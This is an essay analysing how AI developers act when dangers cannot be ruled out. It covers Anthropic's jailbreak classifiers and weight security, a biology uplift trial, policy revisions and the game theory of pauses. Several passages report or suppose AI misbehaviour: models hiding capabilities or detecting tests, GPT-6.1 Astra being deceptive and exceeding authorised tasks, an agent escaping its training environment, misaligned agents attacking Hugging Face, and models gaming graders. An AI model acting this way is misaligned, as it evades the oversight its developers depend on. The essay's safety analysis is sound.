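The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting extended help with a whole process, not to hide single facts that anyone could look up. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. The company paid outsiders to report these jailbreaks, checked conversations afterwards for any it had missed, and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one.

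Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that stored the weights. Because the weights take up a lot of space, this limit would make a thief take longer to copy them and be easier to catch.

The main drawback for users was false alarms, when a classifier blocked a harmless request. Anthropic expected these to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and organisations it had vetted could get exemptions for legitimate work. The classifiers also needed extra computing power. Sharma and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a research version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. Anthropic said it had reduced false alarms significantly since the research stage.

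The safeguards also took up staff time, which was less visible. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, has said they needed help from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defences against jailbreaks without a policy of this kind, but he is unsure whether they were worth all the effort.

Anthropic also could not be sure that the safeguards would work. It expected the first version to be imperfect, and outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix.

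### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards came from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

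The main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

Some results still suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The gap was slightly larger, and statistically significant, among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

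The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than more skilled users would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its tasks were easier than carrying out a whole project.

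Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Better models, and tools that make them easier to use in a laboratory, could change that result. By the time they published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A trial like this takes months, so newer models will usually have replaced the ones it tested by the time its results appear.

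The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people, and the policy did not specify whether making success 1.4 times as likely would count. A larger trial could have given a more precise figure without resolving whether it met the threshold. The decision to apply the protections was still reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May 2025. Anthropic could defend the precaution even if it proved unnecessary, just as Hansson's factory owner could defend buying an expensive fire alarm even if there was never a fire.

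### The grey zone

Nine months after the release, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but still had no compelling evidence that it was high. He calls this state the grey zone. When he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, he expected tests to show clearly when a model had crossed a line, with results convincing enough to help persuade governments to act. He now thinks a developer could lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous.

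When a developer can neither establish nor rule out a danger, what it does depends on its default. Anthropic could follow its default for Opus 4 without much sacrifice, because it had the safeguards ready and could still sell the model. The next thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Those models would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to stop development if it could not refute an argument that a model had plausibly reached one of these thresholds.

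Karnofsky argues that such severe automatic consequences put pressure on risk assessors. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They can easily admit that they can't rule it out if the result is that some harmless requests get blocked, but if work has to stop for a year, they have a strong reason to look for an interpretation of the tests that puts the model below the threshold. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, although he does not think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

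This is one insider's account, and he was defending a change he had led. But Anthropic was finding the judgments harder. In a note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, another of its thresholds. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Similar difficulty with Opus 4 had led it to act as though that model had crossed the relevant threshold. Although it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

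If the consequences of an assessment distort it, a company can weaken those consequences or have somebody with less to lose do the assessment. Karnofsky mainly chose the first. He also supports outside review, but says that few organisations have the necessary expertise and independence, and that nobody has much experience of doing it. Those are good reasons to introduce outside review gradually, but they don't show that weakening the consequences was the better remedy.

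### From required safeguards to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's earlier rules on 24 February. Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals could take the lead. Several revisions followed, including *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
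|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must do | Show that a model is well below a threshold, or add the required safeguards | Keep its ASL-3 protections for weapons risks, and publish its assessment of all the main risks |
| If it can do neither | Restrict the model and pause further training | Not specified; it must delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| Standard for more dangerous models | ASL-4 safeguards, mostly still to be defined | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |

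The new standard works like a safety case. For example, a developer whose model could help novices make biological weapons should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can choose their own methods, which makes sense when nobody knows which will work on future models. But Anthropic admits that people may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and thinks outside bodies should ideally judge. It does not commit to meeting the standard for more dangerous models if other developers don't.

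One threshold in the new policy covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and skill at subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A developer whose systems meet this threshold should argue that they won't carry out such sabotage. The argument can be "relatively simple" when the risk is "merely plausible", and can rely mainly on what the systems are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to restrict and monitor the systems, and to show that they are not inclined to deceive people.

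This resembles the two-stage burden of proof in regulation, because a credible route to harm is enough to require an answer but not to stop the project. One weakness in the simple version of the argument is that a system good at subterfuge might also hide that skill, so tests of its limitations could become unreliable at about the time those limitations disappeared.

Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it estimates how much risk remains after safeguards for the models it has released and some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic weighed benefits and risks when it chose the safeguards, then applied the same rule to every model. Weighing them again in each report lets the company respond to new evidence. But a developer in the grey zone doesn't know how large the risk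 is, and Anthropic also earns money from many of the benefits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an assessment works without a precise probability. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The report supports this with four weaker claims, based on the company's earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

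Several modest reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the same skill at deception let a model get past every check, all four could miss it close to 30% of the time. Anthropic lists related limitations, including that models may realise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

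### Confidence and missing commitments

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superhuman AI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written before the release of Opus 4, they examined the safety policies of five companies, including the March 2025 version of Anthropic's. They focused on Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought those two had the stronger policies.

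One objection to testing models for dangerous capabilities is that a test shows only the least a model can do. Somebody might later get better results with more training or better prompts, and a capable model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 partly answers this objection, because the company treated the uncertainty of its tests as a reason to add safeguards.

The objection to relying on lists of known dangers is harder to answer. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, although it treated uncertainty about weapons as a reason for safeguards. The rule about inconclusive tests protected people only from dangers that the company had already decided to test for.

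Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that some of the numbers would be guesses. They also point out that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. An estimate for unknown dangers would be much less reliable than NASA's, and the surveys of AI experts show how much such figures can vary, but publishing one would at least let other people challenge it.

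Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gave the 2026 policy a more mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their main worry was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. Other companies might weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

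Their view improved as they studied the details. A footnote in the old commitment had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company admit this than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also welcome the coverage of internal models and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards. Their remaining concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to keep secret.

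I think the most serious loss is the old default, under which an inconclusive test for the more dangerous abilities would have counted against going ahead, at least on paper. Now Anthropic can often publish its uncertainty and continue, which leaves critics to show that it should stop. That is hard for them because Anthropic has most of the evidence.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of a "high" level of ability. As a precaution, it treated the system as having reached that level and released it with extra monitoring and filters.

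In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

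The evidence was stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved badly in tests, than for ChatGPT agent, where OpenAI couldn't tell whether the system had a dangerous ability. The test results did not show how likely a catastrophe was, but they showed that Astra failed a standard OpenAI had set. Unlike a mere possibility, they also gave OpenAI something to fix and retest.

The available safeguards also differed. Filters can block a user's request for help with a weapon, but they are less effective against a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work. OpenAI might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on less evidence of danger, or released ChatGPT agent despite more, because of what it thought the safeguards could do. We therefore can't tell from these two cases alone how much the test results mattered.

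Google DeepMind treats uncertain results as an early warning. Its policy defines critical capability levels, and its tests include alerts meant to go off before a model reaches those levels. After an alert, the company assesses the model more closely and plans a response, but it doesn't automatically treat the model as having reached the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards in case a successor reached it.

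Collman and colleagues quote the February 2025 version, which required a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level. It did not clearly require approval for a model that might have reached one, whereas Anthropic's rule at the time explicitly covered such models. An alert that went off early enough could protect people just as well, but the company would have to know how much abilities could grow between tests.

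### What plausibility alone has changed

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company told investors it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this too.

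The policy allows for such a forecast because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include research into much stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training.

| Case | What the developer knew | What it did |
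|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Better results on weapons tests, threshold not ruled out | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Early warning for cyberattacks | Sped up work on safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of dangerous biological ability | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Judged below the research threshold, but hard to rule out | Released it and published a report on sabotage |
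| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled the release |

When developers could not rule out a danger, they added safeguards, prepared better ones, tested more and published their reasoning. In these cases, no developer withheld a model for that reason alone. Even the safeguards usually followed worsening test results, so a scenario without such evidence might have changed much less.

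Companies disclosed these cases or journalists uncovered them, but a company that decided not to train a model might never tell anyone. The developers also chose precautions they could afford, so their choices are weak evidence of what the danger justified. The closest thing to an exception is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

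## Whether one developer should hold back while others continue

Anthropic's pause on releasing new models does not bind Google, OpenAI or anyone else. If they carry on, the pause might make the world much safer, slightly safer or no safer. A developer deciding whether to hold back therefore needs to consider both how large the total risk is and how much stopping would reduce it.

### Marginal risk

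A developer's marginal risk is the amount it adds to the total risk. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one stops, the total falls to 5%. But if the developer that continues would cause a catastrophe in every case in which the other would, the total is 5% whether or not the other stops.

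Stopping may also affect the rival. A developer that stops may no longer be able to do safety research that its rival would have used, or it may persuade the rival to stop too.

| | Both continue | The careful developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% each | 9.75% | 5% |
| The less careful developer alone sets the risk, at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent risks, but the rival's rises to 12% without the careful developer's research | 9.75% | 12% |
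| Independent risks, with a 50% chance that the rival stops too | 9.75% | 2.5% |

Both effects could be possible. If the rival will either stop too or continue with a 12% risk, stopping lowers an original total risk of 9.75% only if the rival is more than about 19% likely to stop. If the original total was 5%, the rival must be more than about 58% likely to stop.

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does. If only the first company to build it matters, stopping would make a good outcome less likely. But if each company could cause a catastrophe independently,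 the chance that things go well with both in the race is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and Anthropic would raise it to 60% by stopping.

Every developer can make the same argument for continuing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that five developers would all fail in the same way. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, yet the risk would disappear if all five stopped. Marginal risk, which takes rivals' behaviour as fixed, is a reasonable basis for one company's decision, but it can't show that the industry as a whole should continue.

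Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to argue from marginal risk but requires it to do so openly. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its next risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for going ahead, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

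Amodei thinks a careful company can do more good by staying in the race. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, when it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that setting an example from second place would work to some extent. A developer that counts its good influence as a reason to continue should therefore also count the extra speed as a reason to hold back.

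### The unilateralist's curse

Developers have to judge how dangerous their models are, and if nobody can measure the danger, their judgments will vary widely. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe groups in which any member can act alone and does so if they think the action would be good for everyone. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, even if all the members mean well and none is biased. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

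If each of *N* developers has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 41%. If one of the five drops out, it is still about 34%.

The problem gets worse as the danger becomes harder to measure. Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, and five developers could release it. The chance that at least one releases it is about 11% if their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 58% if it is 1, and 84% if it is 2. A bad release is therefore more likely in Karnofsky's grey zone, where evidence is weak, even if no developer has become more reckless.

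Real developers probably make many of the same mistakes, because they use similar tests and hire each other's staff. If their errors were identical, the chance of a release in the first example would be 10% instead of 41%. But the model leaves out the money a company can make from a release, which gives the company a reason to be optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One way is to imagine that everyone else has considered the same action and decided against it, and ask whether you would still trust your own estimate. Another is to accept a majority vote. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly calling the model safe, a majority will make that mistake less than 1% of the time.

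A vote among frontier developers would not be neutral, though. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that acting was a bad idea, and a vote among those who are able to act excludes them. In AI, such a vote would exclude anyone who chose not to build frontier models because they thought it was too dangerous.

The curse also applies when any member of a group can block a joint action. Suppose a pause needs all five developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing to join. A worthwhile pause would then fail about 41% of the time. So the developer least worried about AI can both release a system against the others' wishes and block a pause they want.

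One objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that the historical record favours people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might not have improved history overall. They suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The record is also a poor guide to AI catastrophe, because the world survived past mistakes by people who defied their peers.

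A developer that is alone in thinking a model is safe should take its rivals' doubts as a warning. The unilateralist's curse is much less of a reason to hold back if several rivals have already released similar models, because holding back would no longer prevent the harm.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

If one developer holds back, whether others do too depends on what they want. Two simple games describe different possibilities. In each, two developers choose whether to pause or race. The table shows how much one developer values each combination of choices, and the rival's values follow the same pattern.

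| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| You race and the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You pause and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whether or not its rival pauses. If the rival pauses, racing gives the developer a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, 1 instead of 0. Both developers therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the outcome where they both pause and get 3. Promising to pause doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

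In the assurance game, neither developer wants to race alone, perhaps because winning with an unsafe system would be a disaster for the winner too. Each developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. With these values, pausing is better if the developer thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Good evidence that the rival is slowing down can therefore be enough to make pausing the better choice, even without a penalty for racing.

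Critics can also use plausibility arguments to make racing alone less attractive. If developers are convinced that an unsafe system could destroy its own maker, a prisoner's dilemma could become an assurance game. Convincing them may not require a precise probability.

Karnofsky denies that the race as it stood in early 2026 was a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would see it the same way. His denial holds only if some of these companies prefer a race even to a pause that everyone joins. In that case, the developers could not all agree to pause, and only governments could stop the race. He does not name the companies, so their preference is hard to check. He also expects that a developer that slowed down alone while the evidence was weak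 would mostly seem to be crying wolf, although he can imagine a future in which pausing to sound the alarm would be its best option.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic took a similar view when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company fears that less careful rivals would take the lead if it paused alone, and argues that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

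Two commitments in the current policy could still require a delay. They concern models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. In November, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, on the basis of a forecast.

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
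- **Every competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

A third commitment applies when a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

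These commitments don't cover the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They may rarely apply in other cases either. Amodei says American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. However, the policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

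The second commitment would work well in an assurance game, because it removes a careful rival's fear that Anthropic will take advantage of its caution. It would be more useful if outsiders could verify what each company was doing. Otherwise, two developers could both keep going even though each would stop if the other did, because neither could see that the other was ready to stop.

### Calls to slow down together

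In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the whole field, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

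The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Players in an assurance game lack this knowledge, since each may want to pause without knowing that the others do. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

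*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

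His argument was based on option value. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he expected that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else, was to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might need government help because some agreements could be legally difficult. The third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

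OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its restricted training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security protecting the model's weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He was prepared to extend it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve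 the capabilities of later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. It predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities across the field by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay.

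The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of the research, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

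The training delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, so a postponement of only two or three days doesn't show that it failed. Such a short postponement also does the world very little harm. By the earlier count of 150,000 deaths a day, postponing every cure by two and a half days would lead to about 375,000 deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, and better protection against theft could plausibly do that. But nobody could learn much in two or three extra days, so the delay is a poor substitute for the year or two that Amodei wanted.

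One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would be outrageous, and that someone inside the company would expose it. Embedded evaluators could also settle the question, if Anthropic let them see and report how it was using its computers.

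### Halting in order to negotiate

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superhuman AI safe. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause is meant to gain time and convince China that the offer is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

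Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But by his own account, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Taking an extra year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down, either under an agreement or because export controls and better security held it back. He supports all of these measures, so he and Lifland disagree more about what to do before there is an agreement than about whether China matters.

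An advantage of Lifland's proposal is that a pause would help reveal China's intentions. If China wanted to slow down but feared that America would not, a pause could persuade it to negotiate. If China preferred to race, America would lose part of its lead before finding out. The pause would therefore need a time limit, as well as better security to stop China from stealing American models in the meantime.

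### A limit that everyone can measure

An agreement to slow down needs a measure that every company can use. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that companies must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

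OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure. It is lower when a model predicts text better after pretraining, and researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki says the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

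Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised several problems with using loss as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Christiano's warning about models that learn to game their graders gives some support to this concern.

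Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have still become more capable over time, about 52% as fast as the best such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress, so it would be useful for slowing progress but could not stop it by itself.

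These problems seem solvable. Companies could test their models on the same secret text, held by an outside body, and combine loss with a measure of what the finished model can do. Getting every important developer to accept the limit will probably be harder.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some people suspect that companies call for a slowdown because it benefits them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to influence policy before the midterm elections. Experts told the reporter that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the focus on extinction distracted from existing dangers such as military uses of AI. President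 Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. Amodei had already acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

A company can profit from a true warning, so we can't tell from its motive whether the danger is real. Actions that hurt the company are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but it is hard to know how much they hurt. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage.

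The same suspicion applies to the argument for continuing. A company that only wanted to make money would also say it had to keep developing AI because its rivals were worse. A developer would be easier to believe if it accepted limits that outsiders could enforce, even when those limits made it lose the lead. Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is.
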